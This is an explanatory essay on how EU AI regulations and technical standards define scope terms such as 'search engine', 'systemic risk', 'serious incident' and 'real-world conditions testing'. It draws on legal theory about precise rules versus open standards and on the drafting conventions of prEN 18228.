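# How AI safety standards and rules define scope terms such as systemic risk and evaluation

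## What scope terms are and where they are defined

Laws and technical standards on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to the systems, companies and activities their wording covers, and sometimes a single term determines whether a company has a duty. For example, the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, defines a "search engine" as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". A chatbot that answers only from its training does not meet this definition, but one that searches the web arguably does, and OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine, the class for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the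 EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, elections and public security, among other things.

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both responds to prompts and searches the web, as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people who use its search function are only some of ChatGPT's European users. Whether OpenAI must also assess the plain chat function may depend on a second phrase in the same law, "related systems".

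In this case, "search engine" is a scope term, a word or phrase whose meaning decides what a rule or standard applies to. AI safety rules contain many. In the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the term "safety component", which legislators redefined in July 2026, helps decide whether a system is "high-risk". If it is, its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must manage its risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. "Systemic risk" determines which general-purpose AI models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) are subject to extra duties; the Digital Services Act uses the same phrase in a different sense. "Evaluation" determines which tests a provider must run, and "acceptable risk" determines when it may stop making a product safer.

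### Vague, ambiguous, general and contested terms

Critics tend to use "vague" for four different problems with scope terms, each of which needs a different fix. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act, contains examples of all four.

A term is vague if its definition leaves borderline cases unsettled. The Commission wants standards to reflect the "state of the art", which it explains as a developed stage of technical capability that is accepted as good practice, and not necessarily the latest experimental research. That excludes a technique from last week's preprint and includes one that the whole industry has used for years. But if three large developers had adopted a new safeguard last spring, an auditor could not tell from the definition whether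 it would count as good practice yet.

"Accuracy" can mean either a system's ability to do the task its designers built it for or statistical accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a screening tool that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate in the statistical sense but useless at its task. The Commission removed the ambiguity in a couple of sentences by choosing the first, wider meaning and warning against confusing the two, though how much ability is enough remains vague.

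A term is general when it covers a wide range of cases. The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which covers both a faulty lift controller and a biased hiring tool. Drafters often want this breadth, and a broad term can still have fairly clear limits.

A term is hardest to fix when its meaning is contested, with people disagreeing about part of it because their interests or values are at stake. For example, the Commission requested standards which ensure that high-risk systems pose no "unacceptable risks" to important public interests. A provider and a person exposed to its product could agree on the probability and severity of a harm and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, because the provider pays for the precautions and the other person suffers the injury. Better measurement does not settle that disagreement, so somebody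 with authority has to decide.

These conditions can overlap but don't have to. In the ChatGPT case, the term seems vague but not much contested. ChatGPT is a borderline search engine because it searches the web for some prompts and not others, yet Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI had treated it in its own transparency reports as subject to the general search-engine duties since 2024.

### Who defines a term, and with what force

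Readers may have to look in seven places to find out what a term in the AI Act means. In the table, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the three European standards bodies, ISO and IEC are their international counterparts, and the Official Journal is the EU's gazette.

| Layer | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (the articles of the Act) | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Binding |
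| Recital (a numbered reason printed before the articles) | The same legislators | Not binding alone; guides interpretation |
| Delegated act | Commission, under a power in the statute | Binding, but only on non-essential elements |
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding; authorities may treat them as a benchmark |
| Code of practice | Outside experts and stakeholders, with the Commission's help | Voluntary; one way to show compliance |
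| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; creates a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal |
| International standard | ISO and IEC | Voluntary; serves as evidence only |

The definition of a single word is often split between the upper layers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Omnibus, bans AI systems that generate "realistic" intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The article does not define "realistic", but a recital explains that the word refers to a credible depiction of the person's face, voice or body and excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, accordingly treats cartoon-like imagery as outside the ban. That is probably right, but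 a company that relies on the exclusion is depending on a recital rather than on the article itself.

Delegated acts can change a rule's scope without a new statute. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2027 specifying which high-risk systems may skip certain requirements because other product legislation already gives equivalent protection. Guidelines have less formal force but may have nearly as much in practice. In May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines, with worked examples, on which systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026) predicts that market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products) will use them as a benchmark, although they are not obliged to.

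Standards rank below the Act. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission forbade them to contradict any definition in the Act. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the drafters must note the difference in the foreword and in Annex Z, which must also state that the Act's definition prevails. A provider therefore cannot reduce its duties by relying on a narrower definition in a standard.

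International standards may also use a familiar term in a different sense. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, existing ISO and IEC work on AI risk tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. The AI Act concerns risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A bank could therefore manage risks to its own objectives very well while neglecting the risks the Act covers. In its published answers on AI standardisation, the Commission gives a similar reason for not relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems: its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

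### From request to Official Journal

Under the New Approach, which the EU has used since 1985, legislators limit a law to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Article 15 of the AI Act, for instance, requires providers to give high-risk systems an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The standards bodies then have to define "appropriate" in terms an engineer can test.

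The process starts with a standardisation request. The Commission sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and replaced it in June 2025 with a version that matches the final text. It covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules). The standards bodies can refuse a request, but they accepted the one from 2023.

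JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission reported that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They explain the law and warn of problems early, but do not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all the existing drafts in one exercise.

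A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national standards bodies gather comments and vote. Normally, the committee then revises the text and the national bodies vote again. CEN and CENELEC have shortened this process for AI and may publish a draft directly after a positive enquiry vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, a secondary source. The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first to enter enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to another Longterm Wiki entry. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 12 July 2026 as the date CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard.

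Adoption alone gives a standard no legal effect. Adam Leon Smith remarks in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". So the Commission assesses each standard against its request and the legal requirements the standard is supposed to cover. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

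That citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system complying with the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they prove otherwise. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, which Annex Z maps to its clauses. A provider may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance by other means, but it must then make the whole case itself. The European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

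A cited standard can also bring in definitions from another standard through a "normative reference", a clause that makes the other standard indispensable. Anyone using the cited standard to comply then has to follow the other one too. Smith notes that the drafters of prEN 18286 deliberately avoided such references.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission cited EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, on 14 October 2026. It was the first AI Act standard to complete the process, and no other had been cited by early December. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its governance, documentation and control of a system over its life, so the line in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything" overstates its effect. Articles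 9 to 15 cover how much risk is tolerable and how accurate a system must be, and the standards for those articles are unfinished.

The standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. The request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in the Omnibus, citing the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The timetable is now as follows.

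| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
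| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

These dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that legislators did not tie them to the publication of standards and advises companies not to plan on a further extension. The high-risk rules could therefore start to apply while some of their central terms are still not covered by a cited standard.

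None of this standards work spells out the duties that go with systemic risk. The Commission requested standards only for high-risk systems and, as the Joint Research Centre notes, left out the obligations for general-purpose models. It could request standards for those models too, since the Act also allows them a presumption of conformity, but the European Parliament's researchers found no such request as of October 2026. For now, the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code"), which providers may follow to show compliance. In the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators wrote that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

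The Code's own wording also needs interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It uses the method lawyers apply to statutes, working from ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It focuses on the measure that requires providers to allocate four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), on the ground that this measure most needs clarification.

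## Deciding how precise a definition should be

Legislators could have set a number for "appropriate" accuracy in Article 15 of the AI Act, but they left JTC 21 to work out what the word means. Anyone who writes a scope term has the same choice between deciding now which cases it covers and leaving somebody else to interpret it later.

Legal theorists call a precise requirement a rule and an open-ended one a standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Technical standards are supposed to work as rules, so "open standard" is a safer name for the legal kind in this field.

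### What precision costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules from open standards by who works out the content of the law, and when. A lawmaker works out the content of a rule before anyone acts. A court or regulator works out the content of an open standard afterwards, and until then everyone the law might cover has to guess or pay for advice. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, while open standards tend to cost more to follow and enforce. Because a lawmaker writes a rule only once, the case for a rule gets stronger the more often the same question comes up.

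Suppose, for illustration, that a precise definition of "safety component" takes 100 hours longer to write than an open one, and saves 2 hours each time somebody has to decide whether a part falls under it. The time saved equals the extra drafting time after 100 ÷ 2 = 50 decisions. Most of these decisions never reach a court, such as when a lift manufacturer asks its lawyers whether a door sensor counts.

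If the wording stays usable for ten years, five cases a year are enough to recover the 100 units it cost to draft. If the technology moves so fast that drafters have to rewrite the definition every year at full cost, they need 50 cases a year. Rewrites may cost less than the first version. At 40 units each, five years of precise wording cost 100 + (4 × 40) = 260 units, which takes 130 cases to recover, or 26 a year.

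Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. Suppose that under the open wording one company in ten misjudges its duties, and each mistake does 30 units of harm. By preventing those mistakes, the precise definition saves another 3 units per case, for a total of 5, and the break-even point falls from 50 cases to 20. However, precise definitions also cover some harmless products and miss some harmful ones. If this one misclassifies one case in twenty, at 30 units of harm each, the saving drops to 3.5 units per case and the break-even point rises to about 29 cases. If it misclassifies one case in six, the saving is zero and the definition never breaks even.

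By this reasoning, terms that thousands of companies have to apply, such as the high-risk uses in Annex III, are worth defining precisely. "Systemic risk" concerns far fewer companies, because few can train the most advanced models, and those models change every few months. Applying the term so rarely favours open wording, but one misjudged case could do enough harm to justify the work of drafting a precise definition.

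*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates two things that people often conflate when they call a law "precise": how finely the law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, and when somebody supplies the detail. A single speed limit is crude and a table of limits for every road, vehicle and type of weather is detailed, but both are fixed in advance. A court judging "reasonable speed" can consider everything in the table, but only after the drive. So a drafter who finds a rule too crude could write a more detailed rule instead of an open standard. The detail a company needs for certainty also doesn't have to be in the statute, as long as somebody supplies it before the company has to act.

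### What drafters cannot know

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that no legislature could write a complete rule, however much it spent, although cost comparisons can suggest otherwise. He explained his reasons in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961).

Hart gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles and roller skates share only some of a car's features, so whoever applies the rule has to decide whether they are similar enough in the ways that matter. Rules of interpretation can narrow the doubt but cannot remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting. Hart called this property of rules open texture. The idea came from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that language is necessarily open-textured. In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton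 asks whether law has an open texture of its own, beyond that of the words it uses.

Hart's second argument is a reason to think that it does. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not fully decided what they want. When they ban vehicles from a park, they have decided that quiet matters more than cars and buses, but not whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car, because nobody thought of one. A drafter can still fix a meaning for "vehicle" that covers the toy car, but then decides the question "in the dark", as Hart put it, and may get a result that nobody would have wanted.

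The Commission proposed the AI Act well over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how negotiators then added a separate category for general-purpose models. More careful wording in the original proposal would probably not have avoided the need for this addition, because legislators had not yet decided how far a developer should be responsible for what other people do with its model.

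Because a term like "safety" has open texture, its drafter can settle the clear cases but should expect to leave others for later. A lift that falls is unsafe. It is much less clear whether a chatbot is unsafe because some lonely users come to depend on it, since deciding that means choosing between comfort, autonomy and health, which the people who wrote lift rules never had to do.

Open wording is not always the better choice. Hart thought that precise rules work well where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the rest. For example, lawmakers can prohibit killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, instead of requiring "due respect for human life". The ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material seems similar, because it is hard to think of a circumstance that would excuse such a system. Precise rules also suit fairly arbitrary choices that everyone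 needs to make the same way, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Hart described two techniques for regulating cases that vary too much for a single rule. A legislature can require "safe systems" of work and let a specialist body specify what that means for each industry, with no penalties until that body has done so. Or it can require "reasonable care" and leave each person to judge what is reasonable, though a court may later decide they were wrong.

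For high-risk systems, EU legislators relied on something close to Hart's first technique, with JTC 21 as the specialist body, although harmonised standards are voluntary and JTC 21 is not a public authority. If the standards are not ready when the high-risk rules start to apply, providers will have to judge for themselves what is "appropriate" and wait to see whether an authority agrees. The legislators would then be relying on Hart's second technique only because the standards were late.

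### What people cannot agree on

People may have all the facts and still disagree about what to call a case. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains how such a disagreement can go on forever without anyone being confused or dishonest. He imagines a bowling championship with no scores or judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and the supporters of each say their team plays the game best. They all admire the same original team and claim to carry on its way of playing, but disagree about which of its qualities mattered most. No general principle can show who is right. Gallie thought art, democracy and social justice are concepts of this kind.

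He gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. What counts as the achievement changes with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
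6. All sides accept the authority of the same original example.
7. It is plausible that their competition helps to develop what was good in that example.

The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a muddled one. Without a shared example, the parties may be using one word for different things.

"Safety" meets Gallie's first five conditions fairly well. Almost everyone approves of it. It covers protection from accidents, misuse and loss of control of a system, and people rank these differently. New capabilities keep changing what it requires. It is less clear that "safety" meets the sixth condition, because an engineer who certifies lifts and a researcher who worries about human extinction may have no common example of a safe technology in mind. Gallie urged people in such disputes to ask whether they are talking about the same achievement. If they are not, the drafter can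 simply give each meaning its own name.

If they are, a legislature can still fix a meaning for the purposes of one law, but it should not expect the losing side to drop the argument. The dispute will come back when a court interprets the definition or somebody proposes to amend it. Research won't end it either, but Gallie pointed out that the same evidence can rightly change the mind of someone who was wavering and leave a committed opponent unmoved. A report of a serious AI incident, for example, might persuade the undecided members of a standards committee but not the committed opponents.

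Gallie hoped that people who saw their concept as essentially contested would value their rivals as permanent critics and argue better as a result. He admitted that they might instead lose patience with persuasion and turn on their opponents. A milder form of this on a standards committee is to end the discussion and vote, which the committee must eventually do anyway.

His account is about achievements that people praise, so it fits "safety" or "trustworthy AI" better than "systemic risk" or "evaluation", which aren't terms of praise. A drafter who hasn't tried to write a definition could also use it as an excuse.

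Legislators have to pass laws while these disputes continue. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two ways they do this. They can agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", and disagree about what it requires, or they can agree on a particular practice and disagree about the reasons for it. Sunstein considers the first kind of agreement crucial to making a constitution and the second crucial to living under one.

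EU rules on AI probably contain examples of both kinds. An industry group and a consumer group can each support a standard that rules out "unacceptable risks", because supporting it commits neither group to a view on which risks are unacceptable. The ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent looks more like the second kind. One legislator may have voted for it to protect privacy and another to protect women from harassment, without having to agree on which reason was right.

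A committee that cannot agree on a definition of "safety" might still agree on a list of things a safe system must never do. If its members disagree about the list, they may be able to agree on a general phrase instead. A general phrase leaves the disagreement for whoever applies it to resolve. A list gives little help with a case it omits, because its supporters never agreed on a reason that they could extend to the new case.

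### The case for precise wording

A precise definition lets a company find out before it launches a product whether it has a duty. Authorities in the 27 EU member states are more likely to treat the same product in the same way, and they can prove a breach without first arguing about what the law means. Precision also leaves less room for self-serving readings. If a company's duty is to take "appropriate" precautions, it can claim that another month of testing would have been too expensive, and the regulator, which knows far less about the company's costs, may have no good way to check.

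There is also a democratic argument for precise definitions. Under the American "void for vagueness" doctrine, courts strike down criminal laws that do not define an offence specifically enough. *A Political Interpretation of Vagueness Doctrine* (Binder and Fissell, 2019) argues that this largely leaves legislatures to decide what to criminalise, and that they are unlikely to punish conduct they see as both harmless and widespread. Most duties in AI law are not criminal, so the doctrine matters less, but the reasoning still applies to some extent because a legislature that has to be specific also has to take responsibility for who is covered.

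However, a precise boundary can be in the wrong place. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), written with support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, criticises the AI Act's risk categories as predefined and closed. Ebers argues that the Act regulates some systems too heavily and others too lightly because it lacks case-by-case classification and enough evidence for its categories. He also distinguishes risks, which people can quantify, from uncertainties, which they cannot. This is a problem for setting precise limits on the harms of advanced AI, because a numerical limit is unreliable if the estimate behind it is.

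Defenders of precision can answer that people can see the mistakes in a precise definition. Anyone can read a list, notice what is missing and campaign to have it added, whereas mistakes under open wording are scattered across thousands of private decisions. The AI Act also provides ways to correct mistakes, and Ebers himself recommends using guidelines, delegated acts and standards to do so. This is a good answer if corrections come quickly, but the Omnibus came two years after the Act, which is a long time to leave a mistake in place when the leading models change several times a year.

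### The case for open wording

Open wording lasts longer because it can cover products that appear later. It is also harder to evade. If a law applied only to chatbots with more than a million users, a company could split its service in two and keep each half under the limit. The same split would be less likely to free it from a duty on providers of "widely used" chatbots. Sunstein's work also suggests that a general phrase may be all a divided legislature can pass.

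*Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, an essay in legal philosophy, argues that words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" may respect people's intelligence more than exact rules do, because they guide people by requiring judgement. For example, a provider that has to make its system "appropriately" robust must think about who might get hurt if the system fails, while a provider with a checklist can stop at the last item.

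The provider and the authority may both think carefully and still reach different answers, and the authority can fine the provider. The essay recognises that it is hard to get people to apply a norm the same way officials do. Carey also objects that the AI Act's use of "systemic risk" turns uncertainty about the technology into uncertainty about the law, and leaves private companies to make key decisions about what the term covers. A strict reading would burden those companies, so they have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

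Supporters of open wording can reply that a term left open in the statute may still be clear by the time anyone has to comply with it. American courts reason similarly when they judge whether a law is too vague, since they consider implementing regulations, earlier rulings and the word's accepted meaning in the trade as well as the statute's text. For a fast-moving technology, the best arrangement is probably a general term in the statute, with details elsewhere that experts can revise more easily. But this answers Carey only if someone other than the regulated company fills in the details, and does so on time.

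### Choosing a form

Drafters can use forms other than a precise or an open definition, and can combine several in the same law. The AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" by its role in a regulated product or its use in a listed sector. As Carey notes, it contains no general definition of the term. For models with systemic risk, legislators combined a concept (high-impact capabilities) with a computing threshold and a power for the Commission to designate models itself. The table sets out the main forms. In the last row, "user" means the company that must apply the rule.

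| Form | Example | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual: describes the property that matters | "Risk" in the AI Act, as the probability of harm combined with its severity | New kinds of case keep appearing, and a competent body can judge them | Borderline cases stay open until somebody decides them |
| List: names the cases covered | The uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | Many companies need a quick answer, and legislators agree on cases more easily than on reasons | Misses cases that nobody foresaw |
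| Threshold: sets a measurable limit | 45 million monthly users in the EU, for very large search engines | A cheap measurement tracks the property fairly well | Companies can stay just under the limit, and the number goes out of date |
| Delegated to a procedure: names who will decide, and how | Harmonised standards that give content to "appropriate" accuracy | The details change quickly, and the body has the expertise and authority to settle them before the duty applies | The body may be late, or may lack the authority to choose between competing interests |
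| Delegated to the user: leaves the judgement to the company | A provider's own decision on whether a remaining risk is acceptable | Circumstances differ greatly between companies, and an independent party checks the result | The company can choose the reading that costs it least |

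## Writing a definition in a technical standard

When legislators leave a term for a technical standard to define, the experts who write the standard must follow rules for wording definitions. These rules sometimes require them to change the law's wording, and a change made for grammatical reasons can alter which cases the term covers.

### The drafting rules

Most of the rules for writing definitions come from Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the manual for committees that write international standards. CEN and CENELEC use an adapted version, Part 3 of their internal regulations, and CEN's *Reference documents* lists the 2022 edition as current. ISO's *Terminology work* (ISO 704, 2022) covers the theory behind the rules. It is a general guide to writing definitions in law, administration, science and industry.

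The main rule is that a definition must be able to replace its term in a sentence. prEN 18228, the draft standard on AI risk management that JTC 21 sent to public enquiry in May 2026, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a free sample from a standards vendor, contains this and most of the draft's other definitions. If a clause requires a provider to identify "each hazard", replacing the term gives "each potential source of harm", which is still grammatical. The Directives forbid starting a definition with "a" or ending it with a full stop, because either would break the sentence when the definition replaced the term.

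Substitution can also expose mistakes in meaning. Definitions often contain other defined terms, which standards mark with their entry numbers. In prEN 18228, the definition of "risk" depends on "harm", and that of "harm" depends on "interference". If the drafters redefine "interference", they also change the meaning of "harm" and "risk", perhaps without noticing. They can check what a sentence now covers by replacing each defined term with its definition until only ordinary words remain, which is slow but reliable.

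A good definition usually names a broader class and then the features that set the term apart within it. A "deployer", for example, is a person or body (the class) that uses an AI system under its own authority (the distinguishing feature). ISO (2022) lists definitions as deficient if they are circular (explaining a term by using it), inaccurate (covering too much or too little) or negative (describing only what the thing is not). Negative definitions are sometimes unavoidable, as with "nonconformity", which means the failure to fulfil a requirement.

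Definitions must not contain requirements, because readers might miss them. If the definition of "test plan" required providers to test their systems on children, a company that thought it knew what a test plan was might never read the entry, and an auditor working through the numbered requirements might miss it too. For the same reason, ordinary notes in a standard cannot contain requirements. However, the Directives allow a "note to entry", which is printed under a definition, to include an instruction on how to use the term.

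Four verbs have fixed meanings. The examples in the table are invented.

| Verb | Meaning in a standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shall | Requirement | The provider shall keep a log |
| Should | Recommendation | The provider should review the log every week |
| May | Permission | The provider may store the log abroad |
| Can | Possibility or ability | The log can reveal misuse |

"Must" is for obligations that come from outside the standard, such as a law.

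Drafters who borrow a definition must name its source. If they change it, they must also mark it as "modified" and describe the change. This information goes in the source line under the entry, where a reader who knows the original can see what is different if the drafters recorded every change.

### What a scope clause may contain

Clause 1 of a standard, the scope, states the standard's subject, the aspects it covers and the limits on its use. Under the Directives, this clause consists of statements of fact, such as "This document specifies" or "This document is applicable to". It cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, and it should be short enough to serve as a summary in a catalogue.

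prEN 18228 applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the whole life of an AI system. Its scope clause excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face. One sentence looks like a requirement, because it states that the document requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The Directives allow this, since the sentence only describes a duty that the drafters placed in clause 4.4.

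The clause does not restrict the standard to high-risk systems, although Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, applies only to those. A voluntary standard can have a wider scope than the law it supports, so the provider of a low-risk chatbot can use this one. A Slovenian summary in iTeh's catalogue also lists people and organisations that use AI or are affected by it among the standard's readers. The English scope clause mentions only organisations that provide AI systems, so the summary may reflect an earlier plan for the standard.

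The scope of the quality management standard also seems to have changed. The scope clause of the October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), refers simply to organisations that provide AI systems. The summary on the same catalogue page adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. Providers of low-risk systems could still use the standard, but it is now clearer that it was written mainly for other companies.

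How far prEN 18228 extends also depends on its normative references. Clause 2 lists one, a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

### Borrowing from the AI Act

prEN 18228 takes 13 definitions from Article 3 of the AI Act. Most are nearly identical to the original, apart from words such as "means a" that the substitution rule excludes. The table compares the changes that go further with the Act as legislators adopted it in 2024.

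| Term in the draft | Change from the Act | Recorded in the source line? |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | "May" became "can" | Yes |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | "May" became "can"; two notes added | Yes |
| Performance | Term shortened from "performance of an AI system"; two notes added | No |
| Post-market monitoring system | "All" removed and put back in a note | Yes |
| Placing on the market; making available on the market | General-purpose AI models removed | No |
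| Serious incident | "Union law" became "applicable regulatory requirements"; "harm" took on the draft's own meaning | No |
| Real-world conditions testing | Setting reworded; purpose and legal conditions removed; three notes added | Yes, except the notes and the reordered term |

The drafters replaced "may" with "can" to preserve the meaning, because "may" gives permission in a standard. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it might or might not adapt, not that it is allowed to. Under the Act, reasonably foreseeable misuse "may result" from human behaviour that a provider could have predicted. The drafters changed this to "can result" so that the standard would not permit misuse.

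They also added a note that such misuse can be intentional. The Act's definition does not mention intention, so some providers might have assumed that it covered only honest mistakes. Under the note, a provider of a tutoring system would have to consider pupils who deliberately trick it into writing their essays, as well as pupils who misunderstand the instructions. The note probably reflects what the Act already means, but it settles a point that a company could have disputed.

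The Act defines a post-market monitoring system as "all activities" by which providers collect and review experience with their systems after sale. If a clause requires a provider to document "its post-market monitoring system", substituting the definition gives the ungrammatical "its all activities", which may be why the drafters removed "all" from the standard's definition. They then added a note: "For the purpose of this document, activities shall mean all activities."

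The note restores the Act's coverage but is clumsy. "Shall" normally introduces a requirement, although here it might count as an instruction on how to use a term. A bigger problem is that the note applies to the whole document, and "activities" also appears in other definitions. For example, iTeh's sample defines a process as a "set of interrelated or interacting activities", where "all activities" would make little sense. Writing "set of all activities" in the original entry would have avoided both problems without a note.

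For real-world testing, the drafters had to cut a much longer passage. The Act's definition of "testing in real-world conditions" is circular, because it describes temporary testing "in real-world conditions". It then states the purpose of the testing, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. Finally, it provides that such testing does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the provider meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60.

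This last part is a legal rule, and it cannot replace a term in the middle of a sentence. The drafters removed everything from the purpose onwards and explained in the source line that this was for "substitutability" and to avoid references to specific parts of the Act. They also replaced the circular phrase with "in its intended context of use or deployment environment". Their version is better than the original by the standards of ISO 704.

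The draft's definition also covers more than the Act's. Suppose a company lends a diagnostic system to a hospital for a month just to learn whether nurses like the screen layout. This seems to count as real-world conditions testing under the draft, which mentions usability studies in a note. It may not count under the Act, because the company is not checking whether the system conforms to the law. A company that relied on the draft's definition could wrongly conclude that the Act's exemption covered the trial. The draft rightly moves the exemption out of the definition, but a note pointing readers to the Act would have helped.

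The draft standard prEN 18228 narrows two other definitions from the Act without recording the change. In the Act, "placing on the market" covers the first supply of "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" (European Union, 2024). prEN 18228 mentions only AI systems, both there and in its definition of "making available on the market". The omission may do little damage because the standard is about AI systems. But the draft's definition of "provider" still includes someone who develops a general-purpose model and "places it on the market", even though the draft's definition of that phrase no longer covers models.

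### Serious incident

Unrecorded changes matter more in the definition of "serious incident", because meeting the Act's definition can create a duty to report the incident. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that Article 73 applies to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, while a separate article covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission also aims to align its reporting with the framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) where possible. Different wording in a European standard would make that harder.

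The Act lists four outcomes that make an incident serious:

1. a death or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

In the third outcome, prEN 18228 replaces "Union law" with "applicable regulatory requirements", although its source line lists the removal of "means an" as the only change. The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard makes the same substitution, and its source line lists no changes.

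The change probably had a practical reason. CEN has members in 34 countries, seven of which (including Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom) are outside the EU, and every member must adopt a finished European standard as a national one. A phrase that does not depend on EU law is easier to use in those seven countries. However, the wording is inconsistent, since the definition of "placing on the market" still refers to the "Union market".

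The new phrase could cover more than the old one. If a member state bans discrimination on a ground that EU law does not mention, a hiring tool that breaks the ban might cause a serious incident under the draft but not under the Act. The phrase could also cover less, depending on how companies read CEN's quality management draft, which defines a regulatory requirement as something necessary to comply with "applicable regulation", including "at least" the AI Act. A company looking for a lenient reading could claim that "applicable regulation" means only regulations in the ordinary sense, and not obligations under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights or court rulings.

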